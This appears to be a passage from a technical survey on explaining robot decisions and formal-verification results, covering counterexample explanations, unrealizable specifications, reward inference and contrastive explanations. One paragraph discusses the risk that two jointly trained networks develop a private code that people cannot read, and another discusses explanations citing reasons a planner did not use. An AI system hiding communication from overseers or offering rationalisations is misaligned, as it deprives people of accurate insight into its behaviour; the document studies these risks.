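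Feng and colleagues explain counterexamples in plain sentences that follow one template, "The robot ⟨action⟩ when ⟨description⟩." The warehouse example has five actions and 12 descriptions, such as "in pick-up area", so there are 60 possible sentences. The software looks for a counterexample that it can describe in as few of these sentences as possible.

It does this by solving a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. There are three kinds of variable:

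- *p*(*s*) is a number between 0 and 1 for each cell *s*, and tracks the probability of reaching the human zone from there within the counterexample.
- θ(*s*, *a*) is 1 if the robot takes action *a* in cell *s*, and 0 otherwise.
- μ(*a*, *d*) is 1 if the explanation includes the sentence that pairs action *a* with description *d*, and 0 otherwise.

The software minimises Σ μ(*a*, *d*), the number of sentences, subject to five constraints:

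1. *p*(start) > λ. The probability from the starting cell must exceed the limit λ, which is 0.3 here.
2. *p*(*s*) = 1 if *s* is the human zone, because the robot is already there.
3. *p*(*s*) ≤ (1 − θ(*s*, *a*)) + Σ_*s′* *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) *p*(*s′*) for every other cell and every action available in it. If the robot takes action *a*, the first term is zero, and *p*(*s*) can't exceed the average of the values for the cells it might reach. If it doesn't take that action, the right-hand side is at least 1 and the constraint has no effect.
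4. *p*(*s*) ≤ Σ_*a* θ(*s*, *a*). If the robot has no chosen action in a cell, *p*(*s*) must be zero, so the cell drops out of the counterexample.
5. θ(*s*, *a*) ≤ Σ_*d* μ(*a*, *d*), where the sum covers the descriptions that are true of cell *s*. If the robot takes an action there, the explanation needs at least one sentence that covers it.

For going south from the charging station, for example, the third constraint is

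*p*(1) ≤ (1 − θ(1, south)) + 0.1 *p*(2) + 0.9 *p*(4)

With the odds assumed earlier, *p*(4) is 0.52. Cell 2 is outside the counterexample, so *p*(2) is zero, and *p*(1) can be as high as 0.9 × 0.52 = 0.47. This satisfies the first constraint.

However, the constraints allow wrong values of *p*. If two cells lead only to each other, setting *p* to 1 for both satisfies the third constraint, even though a robot moving between them would never reach the human zone. A safe implementation would also need to check that the chosen actions can lead there.

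### From six sentences to four

The simplest explanation has one sentence for each of the six cells. The optimised one has four, because a single sentence covers cells 1, 4 and 5.

| Cell | Six-sentence version | Four-sentence version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves south when in charging station | Moves south when north of pick-up area |
| 4 | Moves south when south of charging station | The same sentence |
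| 5 | Moves south when north of pick-up area | The same sentence |
| 7 | Moves east when west of pick-up area | Unchanged |
| 8 | Moves north when in pick-up area | Unchanged |
| 9 | Stops when in human zone | Unchanged |

Feng and colleagues define three properties of an explanation:

- **Sound:** every sentence corresponds to what the robot does in at least one state of the counterexample.
- **Complete:** exactly one sentence in the explanation describes what the robot does in each state of the counterexample.
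- **Minimal:** no sound and complete explanation of any counterexample to the requirement has fewer sentences.

A second algorithm puts the sentences in order by following the robot's possible routes from the start.

The researchers also tried larger warehouses, in which a magnetic field disturbed the robot's sensors. The robot could have at most a 0.1 probability of entering the human zone. They compared their method with an earlier one that looks for a counterexample with the fewest states, and gave each method an hour.

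| Map | Sentences | States covered | Time | Fewest states (earlier method) | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 | 3 | 9 | 1.4 s | 9 | 0.1 s |
| 20 × 20 | 3 | 39 | 4.4 s | 19 | 24.9 s |
| 30 × 30 | 3 | 29 | 1.5 s | none found | over 1 hour |
| 40 × 40 | 3 | 79 | 17.5 s | none found | over 1 hour |
| 50 × 50 | 3 | 99 | 32.3 s | none found | over 1 hour |

Three sentences were enough for an explanation every time. The shortest explanation does not always go with the smallest counterexample. On the 20 × 20 map, the shortest explanation described a counterexample with 39 states, although 19 would have been enough to break the requirement. Feng and colleagues did not test whether people understood the sentences.

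### What the sentences can get wrong

The explanation "The robot moves south when north of pick-up area" is true of cells 1, 4 and 5, but it reads like a general rule, and the robot may do something else in another cell that fits the description. Feng and colleagues acknowledge this and call their explanations over-approximations.

The sentence could mislead an engineer about cell 6. Cells 1 and 4 count as north of the pick-up area although they are not directly above it, so cell 6, in the same row as cell 4, should count too. An engineer who applied the sentence there would expect the robot to drive into the human zone on purpose. But in one of the researchers' examples of possible sentences, the robot moves north when it is south of the delivery area and north of the human zone. That fits cell 6, where moving north would take the robot to the delivery area.

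Minimising the number of sentences makes this problem worse, because the solver then tends to choose descriptions that fit as many cells as possible. On the largest map, each sentence covers 33 states on average. A designer could reduce the problem by only allowing a sentence if it holds wherever its description fits, but the explanation would be longer.

The four sentences also leave out chance. They state what the robot tries to do, but not that it can slip from the pick-up area into the human zone, which is how the violation happens. The explanation is still complete by the researchers' definition, which only requires a sentence about the action in each state.

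Another problem is that, if the model leaves choices open, the strategy in the counterexample may not be the one the robot actually uses. A requirement on a Markov decision process usually covers every strategy the robot could follow, so a single strategy that breaks the limit is enough to refute it. In the warehouse counterexample, the robot goes north from the pick-up area to cell 5 and then straight back, which is a poor way to deliver parts.

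Suppose an engineer's model of the delivery robot lets it take any of its three corridors. If the engineer checks whether the robot could enter a corridor with more than three people in it, the model checker could return corridor B, which has four. This counterexample would be correct about the model but not about the robot, because with the penalties used earlier, the robot's planner would never choose B in that situation.

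To check whether the robot breaks the limit, the engineer can put its policy into the model, so that each state has only one action and only chance affects what happens next. A counterexample in that model shows how the robot itself can break the limit, as far as the model is accurate. Leaving the choice of actions open is more useful before the engineer has chosen a policy, because if no strategy breaks the limit, every policy is safe.

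### When no controller can meet the requirements

Sometimes a robot breaks a requirement because its requirements conflict. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues give the example of a badly parked car on a road in Singapore with a solid double white line down the middle. One official driving handbook suggests leaving a metre when passing a parked car, and another prohibits crossing the line. Unless the lane is wide enough, a self-driving car can't pass without breaking one of these rules.

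Engineers can discover such conflicts through synthesis, in which software builds a controller from the requirements. If no controller can meet them, synthesis fails, and the engineer needs to know why. *Unsynthesizable Cores* (Raman and Kress-Gazit, 2014) distinguishes two reasons. The requirements are unsatisfiable if the robot would fail in any environment, and unrealizable if at least one permitted environment could make it fail. In either case, the robot can end up in deadlock, with no permitted move, or in livelock, where it can keep moving forever but never reaches a goal.

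| | Deadlock | Livelock |
|---|---|---|
| **Unsatisfiable** | The robot must start in the kitchen and avoid the kitchen. | The robot must patrol a room but avoid the only hall that leads there. |
| **Unrealizable** | A person appears while the robot is in room 5. It must leave the room, but it must also stay where it is. | The robot must reach the far end of a building but keep out of room 5 while it senses a person, and it always senses one. |

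Raman and Kress-Gazit explain the failure with a minimal core, which is a set of requirements that no controller can meet together, though it could meet them if the user removed any one. The last example in the table also required the robot to keep its camera on. An earlier method highlighted that rule along with all the other restrictions, but the minimal core leaves it out.

One way to find a core is to test the restrictions one at a time. The software removes a restriction and checks whether a controller now exists. If one does, the restriction was part of the conflict, and the software puts it back. If not, the software leaves it out for good. The restrictions that remain at the end form a minimal core.

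There may be several minimal cores, and this procedure reports only one. Suppose the robot has to visit the kitchen, but one rule bans it from the kitchen and another bans it from the only hall leading there. If the software tests the kitchen rule first, it discards that rule, because the hall rule alone still makes the task impossible. The core then contains only the task and the hall rule. If a user deleted the hall rule, the kitchen rule would still make the task impossible.

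A second method avoids building so many controllers by searching for a conflict within a fixed number of steps, but it can identify the wrong cause if that number is too small. In the room 5 example, the robot needs at least nine steps to reach its goal. If the search covers only eight, it returns the layout of the building as the reason for failure, because the robot couldn't get there in eight steps even if room 5 were open.

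A core identifies the requirements that conflict, but it does not show how events in the environment can make the robot fail. Software can show this by computing a counterstrategy, a plan for the environment that prevents the robot from meeting its requirements whatever it does. In one example, a robot on the deck of a house has to reach the porch. It must keep out of the kitchen if it senses a person and out of the living room if it senses a fire. The two never occur together, so at least one of the rooms is always open, but the environment can still keep the robot from the porch by alternating which room is closed.

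Counterstrategies can be too complicated to read, so Raman and Kress-Gazit turn them into a game in which the user plays the robot. If the requirements are "Follow me" and "Avoid the kitchen", the environment moves the person into the kitchen. When the user tries to follow, the tool blocks the move and shows the requirement it would break, "Avoid the kitchen".

Rodríguez, Shaik and colleagues (2025), in *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields*, look for the shortest explanation instead. A shield is a component that overrides a learned policy if it is about to do something unsafe. In their simplest example, the environment chooses a whole number *x* at each step and the shield chooses a whole number *y*, under two rules:

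- If *x* is less than 2, *y* must be greater than 1 at the next step.
- If *x* is 2 or more, *y* must be less than *x* at the same step.

The environment can win in two steps by choosing 1 and then 2. At the second step, *y* would have to be both greater than 1 and less than 2, and no whole number is. In logical notation, the software looks for values that satisfy

∃ *x*₀, *x*₁ ∀ *y*₀, *y*₁ ¬(φ₀ ∧ φ₁)

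where φ₀ and φ₁ are the rules at the first and second steps. The formula means that there are two moves by the environment that break the rules whatever the shield does.

This explanation is unconditional because the environment's moves are fixed in advance. In a conditional explanation, the environment can react to what the shield has done, which can make the explanation shorter but harder to follow and much slower to find. In tests on industrial specifications with ten steps, the faster of two methods needed a few seconds of preparation and then hundredths of a second for the unconditional search, but between about six minutes and an hour and a half for the conditional one. But the unconditional search can miss a conflict, because sometimes the environment can win only by reacting.

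The two kinds of explanation can also suggest different repairs. In an example from Rodríguez and colleagues, a drone has to avoid obstacles in the wind. The unconditional explanation showed that the specification allowed wind so strong that the drone would crash whatever it did. The conditional one showed that the specification allowed the wind to change direction at every step, which is unrealistic. An engineer could then restrict the wind in the specification rather than change the drone. This would make a shield possible, but its guarantee would apply only while the real wind stayed within the restriction.

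The explanation can also be given to a language model. *INPROVF* (2025) turns a counterstrategy into brief feedback in ordinary language, which a model uses to suggest new skills for the robot. *From Natural Language Intent to Executable Control* (2026) uses information from failed synthesis to revise how a language model divided a mission into tasks.

### Rebuilding the counterexample from the explanation

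Language models can also explain counterexamples. They are more flexible than Feng and colleagues' template, but they can add details that the counterexample doesn't contain. *Closing the Loop on LLM-Generated RTL Assertions with Quality-Aware Formal Verification* (2026), a paper on computer hardware, sets a suitable standard by requiring an explanation to identify the right moment, signals and cause of failure, and to make no claim that the trace doesn't support.

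Rodriguez, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026), in *Cycle-Consistent Neural Explanation of Formal Verification Certificates*, test this by trying to recover the formal result from the text. Their system works on certificates, which are records of what a verification program found, such as a path to a forbidden state. One neural network writes an explanation of the certificate. A second network sees only the explanation and reconstructs the certificate from it. An ordinary program then compares the facts in the original certificate, *F*(*C*), with those in the reconstruction, *F*(*C′*):

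soundness = |*F*(*C*) ∩ *F*(*C′*)| / |*F*(*C′*)|

completeness = |*F*(*C*) ∩ *F*(*C′*)| / |*F*(*C*)|

Soundness is the share of reconstructed facts that are correct, and completeness is the share of original facts that are reconstructed. Suppose a certificate lists the warehouse path 1, 4, 7, 8, 9, and the explanation mentions only cells 8 and 9. If each cell counts as one fact, soundness is 100%, but completeness is only 40% because the explanation leaves out how the robot got to the pick-up area.

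Feng and colleagues use the same two words differently. Someone who knew the warehouse map and tried to reconstruct the counterexample from "The robot moves south when north of pick-up area" would probably conclude that the robot moves south from all six cells in the top two rows. The counterexample does not include cells 2, 3 and 6, so the explanation would fail the reconstruction test, although it is sound by their definition.

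In a test on 420 certificates from financial compliance workflows, an explanation counted as sound only if the reconstruction contained no wrong facts. The system's explanations were sound for 90.0% of the certificates. When four language models were tested in all 16 combinations of writer and reader, the best pair's explanations were sound in 76.1% of cases.

This comparison gives the specialised system an advantage. With any single setting, it reached at most 61.7%. It reached 90.0% because it had 37 settings available and, for some types of certificate, chose the explanation whose reconstruction preserved the most facts. Each pair of language models had only one attempt per certificate, and more capable models have since come out.

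Two networks that learn together could also develop a private code that people can't read. To check for one, the researchers altered the explanations before the second network read them. Shuffling the words cut the pass rate from 61.7% to 6.2%, and swapping two state names cut it to 17.1%. The second network therefore depends on the words and their order, but the same changes would also disrupt a private code made of words. Training the first network to imitate readable explanations makes such a code less likely, but the researchers accept that they can't rule it out completely.

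Nobody has shown that the method works for robots. The financial certificates use a fixed list of 207 named states and contain no probabilities, so the system has not had to explain a case like the warehouse, where the violation depends on many paths together.

Evidence from the reverse task, translating ordinary language into formal statements, also calls for caution. There, software checks a translation by translating the formal statement back and comparing the result with the original text. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) warns that this round trip does not always reliably show whether a translation is correct. *claimcheck* (2026) cites a comparison on mathematical statements in which a language model that looked at both versions directly had an F1 score of 0.85, compared with 0.65 for the round trip. F1 combines precision and recall and has a maximum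 of 1.

One weakness of a round trip is that the final comparison may depend on a language model's judgement. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) uses a logical solver to check whether two formal versions are equivalent, which makes the comparison exact. A translation mistake can still make a faithful text look wrong.

*Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* (2026) checks explanations without reconstructing anything. It uses a probabilistic model checker to calculate the right answer to a question about a system's decisions, then grades a language model's explanation against that answer. For example, if an explanation put the warehouse robot's chance of entering the human zone at 10%, a model checker could calculate the probability for the same strategy and show whether the figure was right.

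## What a contrast reveals about the robot's decision rule

A correct explanation of one decision may reveal very little about the rule that produced it. How much it reveals depends mostly on the foil, as arithmetic with the three corridors shows.

### What each comparison excludes

Suppose an observer knows that the delivery robot adds one point per metre and *w* points per person, and takes the corridor with the lowest total. The weight *w* is no longer the 5 points used earlier. The observer doesn't know what it is, but assumes that it isn't negative. The totals are:

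- **A:** 20 + *w*
- **B:** 30 + 4*w*
- **C:** 25

When asked why it took A rather than B, the robot can truthfully answer that A was shorter and had fewer people in it. But A's total, 20 + *w*, is less than B's, 30 + 4*w*, for every *w* the observer considers possible. The robot would have made the same choice if it ignored people completely or added 1,000 points for each one, so the observer learns nothing about the weight from the answer.

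The choice of A over C is more informative. It requires 20 + *w* < 25, so *w* must be below 5. (At exactly 5 the corridors tie. The rest of this section ignores ties.) The choice also rules out "take the corridor with the fewest people", which would have sent the robot down C. The rules "take the shortest corridor" and "always take the leftmost" remain possible.

Now suppose two more people enter A, making three, and the robot switches to C. This requires 25 < 20 + 3*w*, so *w* must be above 5/3. Together, the two choices show that *w* is between 5/3 and 5. The switch is also a counterexample to both "shortest" and "leftmost", because A is still the shortest corridor and still on the left. If the robot had stayed in A, *w* would have to be below 5/3, and both simpler rules would remain possible.

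An answer that includes the size of the difference can reveal much more. C's total exceeds A's by 5 − *w*, so if the robot reports a difference of two points, *w* is 3. Even the comparison with B becomes useful, because B's total exceeds A's by 10 + 3*w*, and a reported difference of 19 points also gives *w* = 3. This works only if the reported figure comes from the calculation the robot used to choose.

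The limits on *w* also depend on the observer being right about the form of the rule. "Take the leftmost corridor with fewer than three people in it" fits both choices too, and it has no weight per person. To tell the two rules apart, the observer could empty A and make it 40 metres long, perhaps by adding a detour. The robot would still choose A if it used the leftmost rule, but it would choose C if it used the points rule.

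### Choosing the next question

A question is worth asking only if the remaining possible rules imply different answers. The table shows where the robot would go under each of five rules. In the last column the robot is on its way back, so corridor A is on its right.

| Possible rule | One person in A | Three people in A | One person in A, return trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | A | A | A |
| Leftmost | A | A | Another corridor |
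| Fewest people | C | C | C |
| Points, *w* = 1 | A | A | A |
| Points, *w* = 3 | A | C | A |

The first choice rules out only "fewest people". Putting three people in A separates *w* = 3 from the other three rules, and the return trip separates "leftmost" from the rest.

If the observer is sure of the points rule and considers every remaining weight equally likely, the best question splits the range in half. If the observer knows that *w* is between 5/3 and 5, the midpoint is 10/3. The observer could test that value by closing corridor C and clearing everyone out of B while three people are in A. The robot would then choose between A, at 20 + 3*w*, and B, at 30, and would take A only if *w* were below 10/3. Ten such halvings would reduce the range to about a thousandth of its original width.

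Other questions would add no information about *w*. For example, with one person in A and C lengthened to 30 metres, the robot would take A for any *w* below 10, and the observer already knows that *w* is below 10. If the robot's software can run the policy on imagined situations, as a counterfactual search does, the observer can ask these questions without moving people or walls.

### Several weights at once

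Most robots take more than two things into account. Researchers often assume that the reward is linear, meaning that it is a weighted sum of features such as metres travelled, people passed and battery used. If **w** is the list of weights and **μ** is the list of expected feature totals for an option (discounted if later rewards count for less), a robot that maximises reward will choose the fact over the foil only if

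**w** · (**μ**_fact − **μ**_foil) ≥ 0

Each set of weights is a point in a space with one dimension per feature. The weights that satisfy the inequality lie on one side of a flat boundary, in a region called a half-space. Choosing corridor A rather than C changes the features by −5 metres and +1 person, so −5*w*₁ + *w*₂ ≥ 0. Setting the reward per metre, *w*₁, to −1 gives *w*₂ ≥ −5, a penalty of at most five points per person. The 12.5 minutes of delay per collision in Sukkerd and colleagues' example was a limit of the same kind. Every boundary passes through the point where all the weights are zero, because multiplying them all by the same positive number changes no decision.

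Inverse reinforcement learning infers rewards from behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, pointed out its central difficulty: many reward functions can make the same observed policy optimal. In the extreme case, a reward of zero for everything makes all actions equally good. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) notes that this reward fits any policy, unless one assumes that the actions a robot never takes are worse than those it does take.

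For linear rewards, Ng and Russell also worked out exactly which weights fit a complete policy. Each comparison between an action the policy takes and an alternative in the same state limits the weights to a half-space, and the weights that fit the policy are those that lie in every half-space. Many of these comparisons are redundant, as A over B was, and some are much more informative than others.

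*Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2018) illustrates this with a robot on a grid of six cells, some white and some grey. In one example, the robot avoids grey when a white route is just as short, which shows that grey is no better than white, though the two could be equal. In another, it starts from the top right cell and avoids grey even though some reward weights would make the grey route better. This example alone narrows down the possible weights as much as seeing the whole policy would.

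Their algorithm, Set Cover Optimal Teaching (SCOT), looks for a small set of examples that does this for any policy:

1. It works out the half-spaces for the whole policy and discards the redundant ones.
2. It generates examples of the robot's behaviour from each possible starting point and notes which half-spaces each one reveals.
3. It repeatedly picks the example that reveals the most half-spaces not yet covered, until none are left.

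An earlier method estimated the volume of the remaining region from random points and picked examples that shrank it. This can fail badly when two examples show equally good actions in the same state, because the remaining region becomes flat and has no volume, even though it may still contain many different weights. Brown and Niekum compared the methods on 20 random 9 × 9 grids with eight features, using a program as the learner.

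| Method | Examples chosen | Wrong actions after learning | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier method, 100,000 points | 5.2 | 31.4% | 568 s |
| Earlier method, 10 million points | 8.5 | 18.6% | 10,291 s |
| SCOT | 17.2 | 0.7% | 1 s |

A learner can draw further conclusions if it knows that a teacher chose the examples. If a robot strongly preferred one kind of cell, a good teacher would have shown the robot taking a detour to reach one, so the absence of such an example suggests that it has no such preference. Brown and Niekum built this reasoning into a learning program, which needed fewer examples in a ball-sorting task as a result. A person might reason similarly about a robot's choice of foil, and would be misled if the designer had picked foils that make the robot look good.

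### Teaching people a robot's objective

People usually see a robot only in the situations that happen to come up, and many of these are as uninformative as the choice of A over B. *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* (Huang, Held and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a self-driving car. On an empty highway, the car will stay in its lane at the speed limit however it weighs efficiency against distance from other cars. If it speeds up to merge in front of another car, a passenger learns much more about that trade-off.

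The researchers wrote software that picks the most informative of 21,216 simulated highway situations. When the software modeled viewers as perfect reasoners, it picked only one example, because every other candidate objective would have led to an at least slightly different path, but people can't detect such small differences. The version that taught people best only ruled out an objective if its path was clearly some distance from the one shown.

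Participants watched the examples and then tried to identify the car's behaviour in six new situations, choosing from four options each time. Those taught by the best version did significantly better than those taught by the version that assumed perfect reasoning (p = 0.025), but not significantly better than those who saw random examples (p = 0.23). The number of examples made almost no difference.

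One reason was that people generalised too far. Those who had seen the car merge in front of others, but never behind them, tended to think it always merged in front. In situations that called for merging behind, they did worse than people who had seen no merging at all, even though the examples they saw were accurate. When Huang and colleagues added examples to cover each type of manoeuvre, the software's examples did outperform random ones, though only narrowly (p = 0.049, uncorrected for multiple comparisons).

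Another approach is to choose each example to contradict what the person probably expects. Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2022), in *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a robot that delivers packages across a grid with patches of mud. In the first example, the robot takes two extra steps to go around a patch, so its penalty for crossing mud must be equivalent to at least two steps. A person who sees this might expect it to go around mud every time. In the second example, going around two patches would take four extra steps, and the robot drives straight through. If the direct route crosses only one of them, the penalty is equivalent to at most four steps. The actual penalty is equivalent to three.

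The foil in the second example is the long detour that the person expected. Standard inverse reinforcement learning compares the robot's path only with paths that differ by one initial action, so it would leave out this detour. To find such foils, the software models the weights the person might think the robot uses and works out which path each set of weights would lead them to expect. It then picks the example that would rule out the most sets of weights.

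In a test with 216 people, those taught with this method got 44% of difficult predictions right, compared with 37% for those taught with standard comparisons. On easy predictions they did worse, at 83% compared with 90%. The overall difference was not significant, and the new method took more mental effort. The researchers suspect that the first few examples were too far from what people expected.

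Lee, Simmons and Admoni (2024) added tests between the lessons in *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency*. A wrong answer gives information about the weights the person has in mind, which the software uses to choose the next example. The researchers measured regret, which is how much reward the robot would lose by following the path the person predicted. Among 206 participants, average regret was 0.42 with a fixed series of examples and 0.24, or 43% lower, with tests, corrections and extra examples. Both groups had the same median number of examples and tests. Their ratings of their own understanding did not differ significantly, so asking people whether they understood would not have shown the improvement.

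In both of these experiments, the researchers told participants which features mattered, so they only had to work out the weights. A bystander may not even know that the delivery robot counts people.

The methods also assume that people think in terms of weights. Narayan (2025) provides some evidence for this in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*. Of 25 people asked to explain their predictions, 15 mostly mentioned costs and trade-offs, and they predicted the robot better than most of the others. But the groups were very small, and people who are good at such tasks may simply be more likely to reason this way. Narayan's main idea, having people correct mistaken examples of the robot's behaviour, had no significant effect among 39 participants.

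### One decision or the whole policy

An explanation of why the robot took A rather than C is local, because it covers one decision. A global explanation covers the whole policy. Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, define a global contrastive explanation by comparing the robot's policy, π, with one the person already knows, π_c:

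*E*(*s*) = π(*s*) if π(*s*) ≠ π_c(*s*), and "same as the familiar policy" otherwise

Suppose a person expects the delivery robot to take the shortest corridor, the robot's actual weight is 3 points per person, and only the number of people in A varies.

| People in A | Familiar policy | Robot | Global explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | A | Same |
| 1 | A | A | Same |
| 2 | A | C | Takes C |
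| 3 or more | A | C | Takes C |

A local explanation would cover only one row. The global one shows exactly where the robot departs from the familiar policy, so the person can reconstruct everything the robot does in these situations. The switch between one and two people also shows that the weight is between 2.5 and 5.

A real robot has too many states to list, so Narayanan and colleagues use a decision tree in which some branches end in an action and others in an instruction to follow the familiar policy. They accepted only trees that were right for at least 99% of test states. A small tree might be much less accurate for a complicated learned policy, and would then be a surrogate with its own errors. Leaving out what the two policies share doesn't necessarily help people, since participants in their experiment did at least as well with complete descriptions.

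In *BXRL*, Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026) argue that explaining a single action is often too narrow and explaining a whole policy too broad. They imagine a music service that plays the same song, "The Final Countdown", for 10% of requests. Each of those choices may be unremarkable on its own, and a description of the whole policy would hide the problem among everything the service does well.

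They propose defining a behaviour as a number calculated from the policy. For tailgating, it could be the average probability that a car does not slow down when it is close to the vehicle ahead. They define two contrasts in the same way, where *o* is what the robot observes:

- **Between actions:** π(*a_P* | *o*) − π(*a_Q* | *o*), or how much more likely the robot is to overtake, say, than to stay in its lane.
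- **Between observations:** π(*a* | *o_P*) − π(*a* | *o_Q*), or how much more likely it is to overtake in one situation than in another.

Someone has to choose the observations, and a poor choice can hide the behaviour. If the measure covers only cars 20 metres ahead, it may give a low score to a policy that overtakes at 10 metres. Rachum and colleagues define what needs explaining and suggest how to adapt existing methods to explain it, but have not built such a method.

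### When the whole policy leaves the rule open

In the table of people in corridor A, a robot with a weight of 4 would act like one with a weight of 3. To tell them apart, an observer could put two people in A and lengthen C to 27 metres. The total for A would be 28 with a weight of 4 and 26 with a weight of 3, so only the robot with the higher weight would switch to C.

Some differences between rules would survive any number of such tests. Suppose an engineer gives the robot 8 points for reaching the middle of corridor C and takes them away again when it leaves. Anyone reading the code might think that the robot has a reason to prefer C. But it has to finish the delivery, so it always loses the 8 points again, and its choices stay the same. This is an example of potential shaping, which adds

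γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*)

to the reward for moving from state *s* to state *s′*. Here Φ can assign any number to each state, and γ is the discount factor (1 in this example). According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), no method that relies only on a robot's behaviour can distinguish two rewards that lead to the same policy, and shaping always produces such pairs.

Rewards that depend on chance outcomes are another source of ambiguity. Suppose one robot loses 3 points for every person it passes, and a second loses 300 points for bumping into somebody, which happens with 1% of the people it passes. The average penalty is 3 points per person for both, so they take the same corridors. But the first robot is avoiding people and the second is avoiding collisions, so a faithful explanation of one would be false of the other.

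*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that shaping and this kind of redistribution are the only two sources of ambiguity for one common type of policy. Such a policy sometimes takes worse actions, but less often the worse they are, so its action probabilities reveal how much the actions differ in value. If a robot always takes the best action, an observer learns only which action is best, so even more rewards fit the behaviour. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that behaviour also can't reveal the rewards for situations that never occur. For example, if a building has never had a fire, nobody could tell from a robot's behaviour there whether it has a huge penalty for entering a burning corridor or none.

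These differences matter when the surroundings change. If the floor becomes slippery and the chance of bumping into someone doubles to 2%, the second robot's average penalty rises to 6 points per person. With one person in A, its total for that corridor is 26, so it switches to C. The first robot's total is still 23, so it stays in A. An observer who had seen every decision both robots made on the dry floor could not have predicted this difference.

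The same change also lets the observer tell the robots apart. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a 2022 proof that rewards inferred from a robot's behaviour will transfer to new environments if the transition probabilities differ enough between the environments where people observed it. This holds even if the observations don't fully determine the reward. An engineer may therefore learn more from a few decisions on wet and dry floors than from a complete list of decisions on a dry one.

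Testing the robot's behaviour in many environments still can't show how it computes its choices, since a neural network trained to copy the planner on both wet and dry floors would pass the same tests.

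## How an accurate answer can misrepresent the rule

An explanation can be true of one decision and still suggest a rule that the robot doesn't follow. Feng and colleagues' sentence about moving south, for example, sounded more general than it was. Other explanations mislead because of the reason they cite, the foil they use, the model they describe or the listener's beliefs. Checking an explanation's facts often won't expose the problem, so each kind of error needs its own test.

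### Reasons the robot did not use

Chen and colleagues' grid robot goes east at cell 10 to keep the distance short, but one of its explanations is that east leaves the most flexible route. That is true by the researchers' measure, but it is a rationalisation, meaning a good reason for the action but not one the robot acted on.

In its account of the whole route, the software cites both distance and flexibility at cells 5 and 10, but only distance at cells 12 and 7. If the robot's rule included flexibility, the robot would have to consider it at every cell. The software seems to mention flexibility only where it happens to support a choice that distance has already determined.

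An engineer could confirm this by changing the map so that flexibility changes but distance doesn't. For example, extra junctions beyond cell 15 would give the robot more choices after going south without shortening that route. If the robot were trading distance against flexibility, enough new junctions would make it go south, whereas a robot that only minimises distance would keep going east.

Chen and colleagues also asked 100 people to rate explanations of routes on larger maps. The participants rated their understanding higher when an explanation cited flexibility than when it only stated the action, but their trust was hardly any higher. They placed more trust in explanations that cited the shortest route. So a reason that had nothing to do with a decision can still make people feel they understand the decision better.

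However, a reason can be a fair account of a decision even if the planner didn't use it. Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2019), in *(When) Can AI Bots Lie?*, asked people to imagine searching a building after an earthquake. Rubble has blocked the direct path, so the searcher takes a longer route, and a teammate with an old map asks why. The searcher could answer that the left and right blocks don't connect in the upper part of the building, which is accurate but isn't how the searcher planned the route. Among participants who imagined giving this answer to a human teammate, only 15% objected and more than half approved.

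This answer passes the test that the flexibility explanation fails. If somebody cleared the rubble and reconnected the blocks, the searcher would take the direct path, so the answer summarises facts that the decision depended on. The test can distinguish such a summary from a rationalisation, but it can't show how the searcher used those facts.

### Foils that any rule would reject

The delivery robot's choice of corridor A over corridor B showed nothing about how it weighs people against distance, because A was better on both counts. Software can produce dozens of such comparisons, and together they may look like strong evidence.

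Clifford, Jay and colleagues (2025), in *Know your Trajectory*, explain an agent's whole course of action, or trajectory, in two simulated tasks: landing a spacecraft and swinging up a jointed arm. The method works as follows:

1. It collects trajectories from throughout the agent's training, including bad ones.
2. It scores each trajectory by averaging Δ*Q*(*s*) × *R* over its steps. Δ*Q*(*s*) is the gap in value between the best and worst actions in a state, and *R* measures how close the agent is to its goal.
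3. From the trajectories with the highest scores, it picks the one with the best outcome.
4. At each step of that trajectory, it forbids the action the agent took, forces a different one and then lets the agent continue as usual.

Every alternative took longer in the arm task, and every one earned less reward in the spacecraft task. Clifford and colleagues conclude that the agent's path is "robustly superior to alternatives".

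Because the method compares one of the best available trajectories with versions that contain a forced deviation, almost any sensible objective would favour the original. In the spacecraft task, the alternatives also tended to take longer, so someone who didn't know the reward couldn't tell from the comparison whether the agent was trying to land well or just quickly.

The choice of trajectory also matters. When the researchers used an older score that ignores closeness to the goal, some of the alternatives were better than the original. They treat this as a failure of the older score to identify an optimal trajectory. That is reasonable for finding good behaviour, but an engineer who wants to know how the agent behaves in general would also need to see the trajectories it could have improved.

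To test a foil, an engineer can list the rules the robot could plausibly be following and check whether any would have led it to choose the foil. If none would, comparing the foil with the robot's actual choice can't help tell the rules apart. Sukkerd and colleagues' method for explaining trade-offs largely avoids this problem, because each of its foils does better than the chosen plan on at least one objective.

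### Explanations of a surrogate

Sometimes the explanation comes from a surrogate instead of the robot's own policy. *Explaining a Deep Reinforcement Learning Docking Agent Using Linear Model Trees* (Gjærum, Strümke and colleagues, 2022) uses one to explain a neural network that steers a simulated ship to its berth. The network has two hidden layers of 400 units each, far too many for a person to follow. The surrogate is a tree that sorts situations into regions and calculates a weighted sum of the inputs in each. It runs alongside the network while the network controls the thrusters, and shows how much each input, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, contributed to the action. Those contributions come from the tree's sums, and the network may have computed the same action differently.

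Gjærum and colleagues also specified the order in which the tree uses the inputs, to match the logic of ship guidance systems. This made the tree more accurate and quicker to build. But the tree may look like a sensible guidance system partly because they chose that order.

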